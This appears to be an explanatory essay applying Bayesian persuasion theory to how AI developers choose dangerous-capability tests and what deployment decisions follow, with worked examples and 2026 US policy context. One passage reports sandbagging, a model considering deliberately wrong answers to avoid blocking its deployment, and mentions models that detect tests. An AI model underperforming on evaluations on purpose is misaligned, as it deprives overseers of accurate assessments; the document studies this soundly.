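# When AI developers prefer weak or strong tests of dangerous capabilities: what information-design models predict

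## The developer's choice of test and the deployment decision

AI developers usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. These are abilities that could cause severe harm if someone misused the model or lost control of it. One such ability, finding and exploiting software flaws, motivates much of US AI policy in 2026. The developer often chooses the test, and a decision-maker then allows or refuses deployment. The decision-maker may be a regulator, the company's own board, or the public to which the company answers.

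A developer that wants to deploy a model may prefer a weak or a strong test, depending on how dangerous the decision-maker already thinks the model is. Suppose the decision-maker will accept at most a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If it already puts the chance at 5%, it will approve deployment without a test. A strong test could only hurt the chance of approval, so the developer wants a weak test or none. If the decision-maker puts the chance at 40%, it will not approve deployment without new evidence. A pass on a weak test would not lower its estimate enough, so the developer wants a strong one.

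Economists study such choices under the name Bayesian persuasion. In the founding paper of 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagined a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to order but cannot lie about the findings, and a judge who sees the findings and then convicts or acquits. A developer that designs its own evaluation is in much the same position as the prosecutor. A geometric construction called concavification identifies the test that serves the developer best.

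### Capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes this from a propensity evaluation, which measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down. A model's propensities can also affect its capability results, because a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would block its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model considered giving wrong answers to keep its score under 50%, but it then submitted the correct ones.

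In their safety frameworks, developers define levels of dangerous capability and promise to have certain safeguards in place before they release a model at each level. A threshold in this sense is a level of capability, and the US government uses the word in the same way. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

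In the theory, the deployment threshold t is the highest probability of danger at which the decision-maker still allows deployment. It differs from a framework's threshold, which defines what counts as dangerous, because t determines how sure the decision-maker must be that the model falls below the framework's threshold. The value of t depends on how the harm of deploying a dangerous model compares with the benefit of deploying a safe one. If the harm is nine times the benefit, t is 0.1, because at that probability the expected harm (0.1 × 9) equals the expected benefit (0.9 × 1).

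### Who decides in late 2026

In the United States, the developer formally decides whether to deploy a model. The June order invites developers to give the federal government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly creates no mandatory licence.

Practice has gone further. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, draws the conclusion in its title. It is an advocacy organisation hostile to the administration, though the events it lists are hard to describe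 as purely voluntary. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things nobody outside could say. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent voices.)

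Six large companies also promised independent audits and internal controls in a White House accord they signed in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies added dates in December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each is to hire an external auditor by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

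*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's statute SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Under all three, the developer keeps a large say in which tests its model faces.

### How a test becomes weak or strong

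The developer, or whoever runs the evaluation, has at least six things to settle.

- The tasks. Textbook exercises may miss a model that would do well against real software, and a narrow set leaves out whole kinds of attack.
- The number of attempts. Suppose a dangerous model cracks a given system in one try out of ten and a safe model never does. A single attempt misses the dangerous model 90% of the time. Five independent attempts miss it 59% of the time, and seventeen about 17% of the time, or one in six.
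- The tools. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes evaluations in which AI agents re-plan, retry, use tools or delegate work to reach a goal. The same model answering once from a blank prompt will look less able.
- The effort spent drawing out the model's best performance, or elicitation. Better prompts, extra training on the task and more computing time all raise scores. A half-hearted effort finds a level the model can certainly reach and says little about its ceiling.
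- The pass mark, meaning the score at which the test flags a model as dangerous. If evaluators flag the model above only after two successes in seventeen attempts instead of one, the chance of missing it rises from 17% to 48%.
- The safeguards. Released models refuse many harmful requests. With the refusals switched on, the test measures the product as sold; with them off, it comes closer to the underlying capability. Lu points out that relaxing safeguards brings risks of its own while the test is running.

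Outside testers also depend on what the company lets them see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of disclosure, from a high-level list of safeguards to filter thresholds, classifier weights and safety training data. Fuller disclosure allows a better test of the safeguards but increases the risk of leaks.

A developer may run a weak test without intending to deceive anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of internal evaluations to misaligned incentives and the difficulty of foreseeing what a new system can do. Either cause can produce the same weak test, so the test alone is poor evidence of the developer's motive.

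### What a pass is worth

The prior, p, is the probability before the test that the model has the dangerous capability. The posterior, x, is the same probability once the result is known. Two error rates connect them. The miss rate, m, is the probability that a dangerous model passes, and the false alarm rate, here f, is the probability that the test flags a safe one. Bayes's rule gives the posterior after a pass:

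x = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 0.4, and a test misses one dangerous model in six and never flags a safe one, like the seventeen attempts above. Out of 600 such models, 240 are dangerous and 360 are safe. The test passes 40 of the dangerous models and all the safe ones, so the posterior probability that a passing model is dangerous is 40/400, or 0.1. That is just low enough for a decision-maker with a deployment threshold of 0.1 to deploy the model. If the test missed half the dangerous models, 120 of them would pass and the posterior would be 120/480, or 0.25, which is too high for the decision-maker to deploy.

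A flagged model in this example is certainly dangerous, so its posterior is 1. The test flags 200 of the 600 models, and the other 400 have a posterior of 0.1, so the average posterior is 0.4, the same as the prior. The average posterior equals the prior for any test, a property economists call Bayes plausibility. A developer therefore cannot choose a test that makes a model look safer after one result without making it look more dangerous after another.

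The test in the example is one-sided because it makes only one of the two kinds of error. An uninformative test, the weakest kind, passes dangerous and safe models equally often, so the posterior stays at the prior of 0.4.

### Informative is not the same as tough

"Strong" can mean two things here, and the first is "more informative." One test is more informative than another if adding noise to the first produces the second. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in six. Clearing two in every five flagged models at random turns it into a test that misses one in two, so the original is more informative. This ranking is called the Blackwell order, after the statistician David Blackwell. He showed in the early 1950s that one test ranks above another if and only if every decision-maker, whatever its aims, does at least as well with the higher one.

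Toughness is only a matter of where the pass mark lies. Imagine an evaluation with three possible scores:

| Score | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 1/2 | 1/6 |

A tough version of the test passes only models with a low score. It misses one dangerous model in six but flags half the safe ones. A lenient version passes models with low or middle scores, so it misses half the dangerous models but flags only one safe model in six. With a prior of 0.4, a pass on the tough version lowers the probability of danger to 0.18, compared with 0.29 on the lenient one. But a flag on the tough version raises it only to 0.53, compared with 0.67. The Blackwell order does not rank the two versions, because a pass is stronger evidence of safety on the tough one while a flag is stronger evidence of danger on the lenient one. Publishing the score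 itself would be more informative than either. When safe models never succeed at the tasks, as in the seventeen attempts, a tougher pass mark does make the test more informative, which is perhaps why people confuse toughness with informativeness.

### Three assumptions

The basic model of persuasion, as stated in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), requires that both sides start from the same prior, that the sender commits to a signal before seeing any outcome, and that the receiver sees both the design and the result. In AI testing, this means that everyone can see the test design and the developer cannot hide the result.

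The assumption that the developer and the decision-maker share a prior is doubtful, because the developer has worked with the model for months. If the developer thinks the chance of danger is 0.2 and the decision-maker thinks it is 0.4, a pass that lowers the developer's estimate to 0.04 lowers the decision-maker's to 0.1.

The decision-maker needs to know the test's design because interpreting a pass requires knowing how often the test misses a dangerous capability. If the developer announces seventeen attempts but secretly makes only five, the decision-maker will conclude from a pass that the probability the model has the capability is 0.1, when the correct figure is 0.28. The federal benchmarking process is classified, so at least one important test is largely hidden from the public, although the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers.

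A developer can also hide results. If it may run the one-in-six test three times in private and publish any pass it gets, the effective miss rate is 42%, and a published pass warrants a posterior of 0.22. Something like this has happened with leaderboards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. Outside assessments do not remove the problem by themselves. The options in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) range from detailed public reports to keeping the assessment's existence secret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's framework at 90% for sharing evaluation results with relevant parties but at 50% for replication by third parties, which the framework does not require. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats developers' disclosures as strategic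 acts and warns that, because it relies on their published evidence, any selection in that evidence also affects its own analysis.

### Formal models of AI testing so far

Theorists have mostly studied strategic behaviour other than the developer's choice of how much its test reveals. In work on test gaming, the AI itself may act strategically. Kovařík and colleagues begin with a naive calculation: if a misaligned model misbehaves on 1% of inputs and the prior probability of misalignment is 50%, a clean record over 1,000 tests leaves odds of less than 1 in 20,000 that the model is misaligned. That figure is unreliable if the model can tell a test from real use. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study developers who train to the benchmark. They prove that no fixed, published list of tasks can give a developer reason to prepare for anything outside it. Drawing the tasks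 at random can give that reason, until developers learn the distribution over repeated rounds. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Laufer, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), comes closer to the developer's choice of test because it treats evaluation design as self-interested behaviour by the institution that runs the evaluation.

Other models give the choice to the regulator. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the developer is more optimistic than society, and the best policy has two stages. The regulator either approves release or requires a trial of a set size, and after a trial it decides again. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for rules to keep out every non-compliant provider without losing a compliant one. Any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing, because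 otherwise a provider could pass by switching between two bad ones. Two 2026 papers are about release. Gans's *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* covers its timing and the liability attached to it, and *The Oracle's Gambit* uses a game calibrated on cyber benchmarks.

*Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a direct application. In its model, a principal wants to influence a decision-maker but has to work through an intermediary, who privately chooses how thoroughly to investigate and bears the cost. The principal can base payment only on the decision-maker's final action, so it cannot induce some of the tests it would like and has to pay more to induce others. The paper gives AI auditors as one example, alongside credit rating agencies and consultants. No published model seems to derive how informative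 a dangerous-capability test a developer facing a deployment decision would choose, so most of that prediction has to come from the general theory.

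## The basic result: no test below the threshold, a one-sided test above it

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked when one person can change another's decision by choosing what evidence to produce. This can work even though the other person is fully rational, sees the evidence, and knows why the first person chose to produce it.

If a developer cares only about deployment, information-design theory predicts exactly how weak or strong a test it will want. Above the threshold, the developer's best test passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as the decision-maker will tolerate.

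### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. The judge and the prosecutor both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must by law report everything the investigation finds.

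Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time.

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains this result by sorting ten defendants into two piles, labelled "convict" and "acquit". Three of the ten are guilty. A perfect investigation puts those three in the "convict" pile and the seven innocent ones in the other. The prosecutor can then move innocent defendants across, one at a time:

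| Innocent defendants in the "convict" pile | Probability of guilt in that pile | Convictions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0 |

With three innocent defendants in the pile, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. A fourth would lead the judge to acquit everyone in the pile.

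The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, so nobody has deceived the judge. Each conviction is still a reasonable decision given the evidence.

### Finding the best test on a graph

Trial and error solves the courtroom example. For harder cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow search over posteriors instead of tests. Any test satisfies Bayes plausibility, meaning that its posteriors average out to the prior. They prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors that averages out to the prior, some test produces them. In that test, the chance of a result in a given state is the posterior probability of the state after that result, multiplied by the overall probability of the result and divided by the prior probability of the state. In the courtroom, the chance that the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant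 is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three in seven.

They also show that the sender never needs a test with more results than the receiver has actions. Since a decision-maker can only allow or refuse deployment, a test with two results, pass and flag, is enough.

The payoff curve, v, gives the sender's expected payoff at each posterior. The prosecutor's curve is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A test with two results gives two posteriors, and so two points on the curve. If we draw a straight line between these points, its height at the prior is the sender's expected payoff from the test. This works because the same weights that average the two posteriors to the prior also average the two payoffs.

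The best test is therefore the one whose line is highest at the prior. Plotting that height for every prior gives a second curve, V, the lowest concave curve on or above v. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Kamenica and Gentzkow call V the concave closure of v, and drawing it is called concavification. In the courtroom example, V rises in a straight line from 0 when the probability of guilt is 0 to 1 when it is 0.5, and then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6, which matches the 60% conviction rate. A sender gains from running a test exactly when V is higher than v at the prior.

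If v is concave, so that it bulges upwards, no line between two of its points rises above it. V then equals v, and the sender can do no better than disclose nothing. If v is convex, so that it sags, the highest line joins the two ends of the graph. These ends represent certainty, so the sender prefers full disclosure.

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate both cases with a lobbyist who can pay for a study. A politician will read the study and then set policy at the best estimate of what is good for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of what is good for society and a fixed target. If society's interest has more than half the weight, the lobbyist's payoff curve is convex and the lobbyist pays for a fully revealing study. If it has less than half, the curve is concave and the lobbyist pays for no study. How extreme the target is doesn't matter, because the expected loss it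 causes is the same whichever study the lobbyist chooses.

Many payoff curves are neither concave nor convex, and for these concavification does not always lead to a one-sided test. In *Games with incomplete information*, Forges (2019) gives an example with two peaks of height 1/2, at posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, and a low point of 0 halfway between them. At a prior of 1/2, a sender who reveals nothing gets 0. The best test moves the receiver's belief to one of the two peaks and gives the sender 1/2. Neither result leaves the receiver certain, so this test makes both kinds of error. The developer's best test is one-sided because of the particular shape of the developer's payoff curve.

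The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Forges traces it to reports that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the US disarmament agency between 1966 and 1968 and published as a book in 1995. A major concern in those reports was that US forces would reveal what they knew by using it. Aumann and Maschler modelled this as an infinitely repeated game between two players, only one of whom knows the true state of the world. The most the informed player can guarantee is the concave closure of what that player would get by ignoring the information.

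Kamenica and Gentzkow credit this work and call the two problems mathematically analogous. Forges accepts the analogy only for the first part of the older result. Aumann and Maschler's informed player already knows the truth and might profit from misleading the other player about it, whereas the sender in Bayesian persuasion picks the test before knowing the truth and cannot lie about the result. The harder part of the older proof shows that the uninformed player can stop the informed one from getting more, and Bayesian persuasion does not need that step.

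### Applying the method to a developer

In an AI-testing version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the developer replaces the prosecutor and deployment replaces conviction. Suppose the developer earns 1 if the decision-maker allows deployment and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the AI model can do. The graph is a mirror image of the courtroom one because the developer wants the probability of danger to be low, whereas the prosecutor wanted the probability of guilt to be high. The developer's payoff is 1 for every posterior probability of danger from 0 up to the deployment threshold t, and 0 beyond it.

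The concave closure of this curve equals 1 up to t, then falls in a straight line to 0 where danger is certain. At a prior p above t, its height is (1 − p)/(1 − t). The concave closure and the general properties of the best test come from Kamenica and Gentzkow. The step at t, and the formulas and numbers that follow from it, are an application of their theory.

No evaluation can settle for certain what a model is able to do, but a perfect test can still be defined. Kamenica and Gentzkow address this kind of problem by redefining the state of the world. "Dangerous" can mean that the most informative evaluation the developer could run would flag the model. That evaluation is then the perfect test, and choosing a weaker test amounts to choosing how much noise to add to it. The prior and the threshold have to use the same definition of "dangerous".

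The payoffs are also crude. A real developer may suffer if it releases a dangerous model, or gain when customers believe its model is powerful, and either would change the shape of the curve. Kovařík and colleagues defend simple models of AI testing by arguing that unrealistic assumptions are easier to notice when they are stated explicitly.

### When the decision-maker would already approve

Suppose the prior probability of danger is 0.05 and the deployment threshold is 0.1. Without a test, the decision-maker allows deployment and the developer earns 1. A perfect test would flag the model 5% of the time, lowering the developer's expected payoff to 0.95. A test that misses one dangerous model in six and never flags a safe one would lower it to about 0.96. On the graph, the prior lies on the flat part of the curve, where v equals V, so no test can raise the developer's expected payoff.

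Some tests, however, leave the developer no worse off than no test. The developer loses only if some result can push the posterior past 0.1. For example, a test might flag 40% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so the test flags 20 dangerous models and 190 safe ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 20/210, or 0.095. This is below 0.1, so the decision-maker still deploys flagged models, and the developer still earns 1.

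In general, a flag is harmless to the developer if the test flags dangerous models at most [t/(1 − t)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)] times as often as safe ones. With these numbers, the limit is 19/9, or about 2.1. If the prior were 0.01, the limit would be 11, so a fairly informative test could still be harmless. The further the prior lies below the threshold, the more informative a test can be without harming the developer.

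The theory therefore predicts that a developer in this position will run either no test or a harmless one, but small considerations outside the model could decide which. If testing costs money or delays the release, the developer will skip it. If a law requires a test or the public expects one, the developer will run a harmless one.

This makes the prediction hard to check. A developer can run many evaluations on a model that everyone already expected to be released, and this is compatible with the theory as long as no result could have stopped the release. It would count against the theory if a developer freely chose a test that could have blocked a model the decision-maker was ready to approve. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what the decision-maker would have done after a bad result, and developers rarely have to reveal that when the result is good.

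### When the decision-maker would refuse

Now suppose the prior is 0.4 and the threshold is still 0.1. Without a test, the decision-maker refuses and the developer earns 0. A perfect test passes all the safe models, so the developer earns 0.6 on average. The developer can do slightly better with a test that also passes some dangerous models.

The earlier group of 600 models has 360 safe models and 240 dangerous ones. As in the courtroom, we can start with the perfect test, which passes only the safe models, and then let dangerous models pass one at a time. When 40 dangerous models pass, the probability that a passing model is dangerous is exactly 0.1. With 41, it is just over 0.102, and the decision-maker refuses every model that passes. The developer's best test therefore misses one dangerous model in six and passes a model with probability 400/600, or two-thirds.

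The same reasoning gives a formula. If every safe model passes, the posterior after a pass is p·m / (p·m + 1 − p). Setting this equal to t and solving for the miss rate m gives:

m = t(1 − p) / [p(1 − t)]

With p = 0.4 and t = 0.1, m is 0.06/0.36, or 1/6. The probability of a pass is the share of safe models plus the share of dangerous ones that slip through:

(1 − p) + p·m = (1 − p)/(1 − t)

With the same numbers this is 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, which is also the height of V at the prior.

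Every safe model passes because a false alarm only hurts the developer. A flagged safe model isn't deployed, and it can't lower the share of dangerous models among those that pass. At a threshold of 0.1, one dangerous model can pass for every nine safe ones. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, 324 safe models would pass, along with at most 36 dangerous ones. The total would be 360, which gives the developer the same 0.6 it gets from a perfect test.

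The one-sided test flags only dangerous models, so a flag leaves the decision-maker certain that the model is dangerous. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that if the sender's best test leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is right.

After a pass, the decision-maker's posterior probability that the AI model is dangerous is exactly 0.1, which leaves it indifferent between deploying and refusing. If the posterior were lower, the developer could let a few more dangerous models pass without losing approval, so the test would not be the best one for the developer. The formal model assumes that an indifferent decision-maker deploys. This assumption has little effect on the result, because a developer could aim for a posterior of 0.099 instead and reduce its chance of a pass by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

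Such a developer prefers a strong test only because a pass must be convincing enough to win approval. Any accuracy beyond that reduces its chance of deployment. Given a choice between a perfect test and no test, it would choose the perfect test, since a 0.6 chance of deployment is much better than 0 and only a little worse than the 2/3 it would get from its preferred test.

### Keeping to the chosen test

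The calculation assumes that the developer neither runs further tests nor hides a bad result.

After running its best test, the developer doesn't want to run more tests openly. If the model passes, the posterior probability that it is dangerous is already at the threshold, and another informative test could push it over. If the model is flagged, it is certainly dangerous, and no honest test will help the developer. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that optimal tests in general leave no incentive for further open testing.

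Hiding results matters less if the decision-maker knows which test the developer ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who can withhold a result but cannot fake one, and find the same possible outcomes as when the sender must report everything, because the decision-maker can treat silence as a warning sign. Their practical example is medicine, where the major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients. A public register of planned AI evaluations would similarly let decision-makers notice when a result is missing.

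*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) relaxes the commitment assumption further. In its model, the sender cannot commit to anything, gathers information in private, and then chooses which verifiable findings to disclose. Under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as with full commitment. The construction is relatively simple when the sender's motives are transparent, as they are for a developer known to want deployment.

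These results assume that the decision-maker knows to be suspicious, so one who takes a published pass at face value may still be misled. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* establishes only that a good equilibrium for the sender exists, and other equilibria may be worse for the sender. If the decision-maker reasons correctly, two-thirds is the most the developer can get, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain.

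### What the decision-maker gains

A test that catches five dangerous models in six sounds useful to the decision-maker. In this model it is worth nothing.

At a threshold of 0.1, deploying a safe model counts as a benefit of 1 and deploying a dangerous one as a harm of 9. If the decision-maker refuses every model, the total is 0. With the developer's preferred test, the decision-maker deploys 360 safe models and 40 dangerous ones, for a total of 360 − 9 × 40, which is again 0. A perfect test would give a total of 360, or 0.6 per model.

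This is because a decision-maker who is indifferent between deploying and refusing the models that pass could refuse them all and be no worse off. The judge likewise reaches the right verdict 70% of the time whether by always acquitting or by following the prosecutor's investigation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in car sales. A dealer who can design the test drive will honestly tell some customers that the car doesn't suit them, which makes the others just confident enough to buy. Customers as a group gain nothing from this honesty.

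Below the threshold, the decision-maker also learns nothing of use. With a prior of 0.05, deploying every model without a test is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 per model, while a perfect test would raise this to 0.95. The developer avoids that test because it would bring a 5% chance of refusal.

After a model passes the developer's test, a decision-maker would benefit from running even a modest test of its own. Suppose this second test catches half of the dangerous models the developer's test missed and never flags a safe one. The decision-maker would then deploy 360 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, and gain 180 in total, or 0.3 per model. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise note that the judge would benefit from even a little more information after the investigation incriminates a defendant. But a developer that expects a second test will take it into account when choosing the first.

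### Stricter thresholds and higher priors

The miss rate of the developer's preferred test equals the odds of danger at the threshold, t/(1 − t), divided by the odds of danger at the prior, p/(1 − p). The further the decision-maker's belief has to fall to reach the threshold, the smaller the share of dangerous models the test can miss.

The last column of the table converts the miss rate into a number of attempts at the earlier task, which a dangerous model solves one time in ten and a safe model never solves.

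| Prior (p) | Threshold (t) | Preferred miss rate | Chance of a pass | Chance of a pass on a perfect test | Attempts, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.978 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.222 | 0.20 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.632 | 0.60 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.606 | 0.60 | 40 |

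Above the threshold, the developer wants a very strong test only when the decision-maker starts out far from approval, either because the model looks dangerous or because the threshold is strict. At a prior of 0.12, passing a test that misses four in five dangerous models is enough for approval, so the developer would choose a test with two attempts over one with seventeen.

Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the preferred miss rate by a factor of eleven, while the developer's chance of a pass falls by only six percentage points. A strict decision-maker therefore gets much better information, provided that a sufficiently accurate test exists and is cheap to run. A lenient one gets less information because it will approve after a weaker test. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe more generally that the sender (here, the developer) may reveal less when the two sides' preferences move closer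 together.

In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2022) studied which changes lead a sender to choose a more informative test. In one of their examples, a seller does not know how good a buyer's alternatives are. If the alternatives tend to improve, the buyer becomes harder to persuade, and the seller provides more information under some conditions on how the alternatives are distributed. This is close to the effect of a stricter threshold.

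They found no such rule for the prior. Even within a well-behaved family of S-shaped payoff curves, no change in the prior makes the sender's preferred test more informative for every curve. With Forges's two-peaked curve, for example, a sender at a prior of 1/2 wants an informative test, but one at 3/4 is already on a peak and wants none. The finding that developers want sharper tests for more dangerous-looking models therefore depends on the step in the developer's payoff curve, while the effect of a stricter threshold is better supported.

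This gives the decision-maker a reason to announce a stricter threshold than the one it would choose case by case. Suppose its true threshold is 0.1, but it commits in advance to refusing any model with a posterior above 0.01. The developer responds with the test in the last row of the table, and the decision-maker's gain rises from 0 to about 0.55 per model, close to the 0.6 it would get from a perfect test. An announced threshold of 0.05 would give it about 0.32.

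In the extreme case, the decision-maker promises to refuse deployment whenever any doubt remains. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender will reveal everything if the receiver can make and keep such a promise. The promise is hard to keep because, if a developer presented a posterior of 0.05, the decision-maker would do better in that case by allowing deployment. A developer that expects the decision-maker to give in has no reason to run the sharper test. The developer also has to know the standard before it chooses the test, so a standard kept secret from it has no such effect.

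Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, studied a receiver who can commit in this way but does not know the sender's exact preferences or which tests the sender can run. They found that a receiver who takes the best action after each result can, in the worst case, lose the entire value of full information, just as the decision-maker does here. Threatening to refuse a model unless the sender runs a perfect test is also risky, because if the sender has no such test, the receiver refuses models it should have accepted.

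Their solution is a quota. For example, a chief executive who has to cut staff might dismiss 10% of every division, whatever the evaluations show. A division's manager then cannot protect its size with a vague evaluation, and might as well design one that identifies the right people to dismiss. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that decides in advance what share of models it will approve. The argument holds only if the sender at least partly shares the receiver's goals. Under a quota, a developer that earns 1 from deployment and cares about nothing else would have no reason to prefer an accurate test to a useless one.

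## When the tests on offer are limited or the threshold is uncertain

In the basic model, the developer can choose a test with any error rates and knows exactly how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Real developers may have only some tests to choose from. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) attributes such limits to the sender's technology and resources, and to regulations or third parties that may rule some tests out. Real developers also have to guess how a regulator or board will react to a result, and the reaction may fall somewhere between approval and rejection.

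Economists studied these complications mostly with product reviews, technical standards and investment decisions in mind. The numbers below come from applying their models to AI developers, a case they did not consider.

### Tests that are equally accurate on safe and dangerous models

Suppose every available test is right with probability q, whether the model is safe or dangerous. A test with q = 0.9 misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer can choose q but cannot trade one kind of error for the other, so it can no longer use the one-sided test from the basic result.

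A flag from such a test multiplies the odds of danger by q/(1 − q), and a pass divides them by the same number. With q = 0.9, that number is 9. The deployment threshold is again 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9.

At a prior of 0.05, the odds of danger are 1 to 19. A flag raises them past the threshold only if it multiplies them by more than 19/9, which requires an accuracy above 19/28, or about 68%. A test below that accuracy can't block deployment, so the developer is indifferent between such a test and no test. Just above 68%, the chance of deployment drops from 1 to about 0.66, because the decision-maker now refuses every flagged model and the test still flags nearly a third of the safe ones. The chance then rises with accuracy, to 0.86 at 90% and 0.95 for a perfect test. If a law required an accuracy of at least 70%, this developer would want a much more accurate test than the law required, provided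 that accuracy cost nothing.

At a prior of 0.4 that the model is dangerous, a pass has to divide the odds of danger by at least 6, so a test with accuracy q below 6/7 (about 86%) is useless to the developer. Above that point, the chance of a pass is 0.4 + 0.2q, which rises from 0.571 at the minimum accuracy to 0.6 for a perfect test, so the developer prefers the perfect test. If it could choose the error rates freely, it would prefer a test that passes one in six dangerous models.

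At a prior of 0.7, a test must be at least 21/22 accurate, or about 95%, for a pass to clear the model. The chance of a pass is now 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as accuracy q rises, so the developer wants the least accurate test that meets this minimum.

| Prior | Critical accuracy | Chance of deployment at that accuracy | With a perfect test | With free choice of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | harmless up to 68% | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
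| 0.4 | useless below 86% | 0.571 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| 0.7 | useless below 95% | 0.318 | 0.3 | 0.333 |

The developer's preference between more and less accurate tests reverses at a prior of 1/2. Extra accuracy passes more safe models and fewer dangerous ones, which helps the developer only if safe models are more common. The basic prediction therefore still broadly holds: the developer wants no test that could block the model below the threshold, and an informative test above it. But here the developer prefers a test that is just convincing enough only when the model is more likely to be dangerous than safe.

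### Repeating a test or blurring its result

A developer whose best test is too weak may be able to run it more than once. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 0.4 and the best test is 80% accurate. Passing once lowers the probability to 0.14, which is still too high to deploy, but passing twice lowers it to 0.04, which is low enough. If the developer runs the test twice and publishes both results, its chance of deployment rises from 0 to 0.4.

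The developer can do better by deciding after each result whether to test again. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* analyses this case. If the developer keeps testing until passes outnumber flags by two, every safe model eventually reaches that point, and so does one dangerous model in sixteen. Out of 600 models, 360 safe and 15 dangerous ones are approved, so the developer's chance of approval is 0.625, which is higher than with a perfect test. With a limit of four runs, the chance is 0.53.

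The decision-maker sees every result, and a model with two more passes than flags has only a 4% chance of being dangerous. This calculation assumes that errors are independent from one run to the next. If a test misses a dangerous model because its tasks leave out a whole kind of attack, the test will miss that model again when it is rerun.

A developer can also have the opposite problem, a test that is better than it needs. Ball and Espín-Sánchez's *Experimental Persuasion* compares a sender who must choose from a fixed set of tests with one who can also commit to garbling the outcome. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) covers a related case where the cost of providing information limits how informative a test can be.

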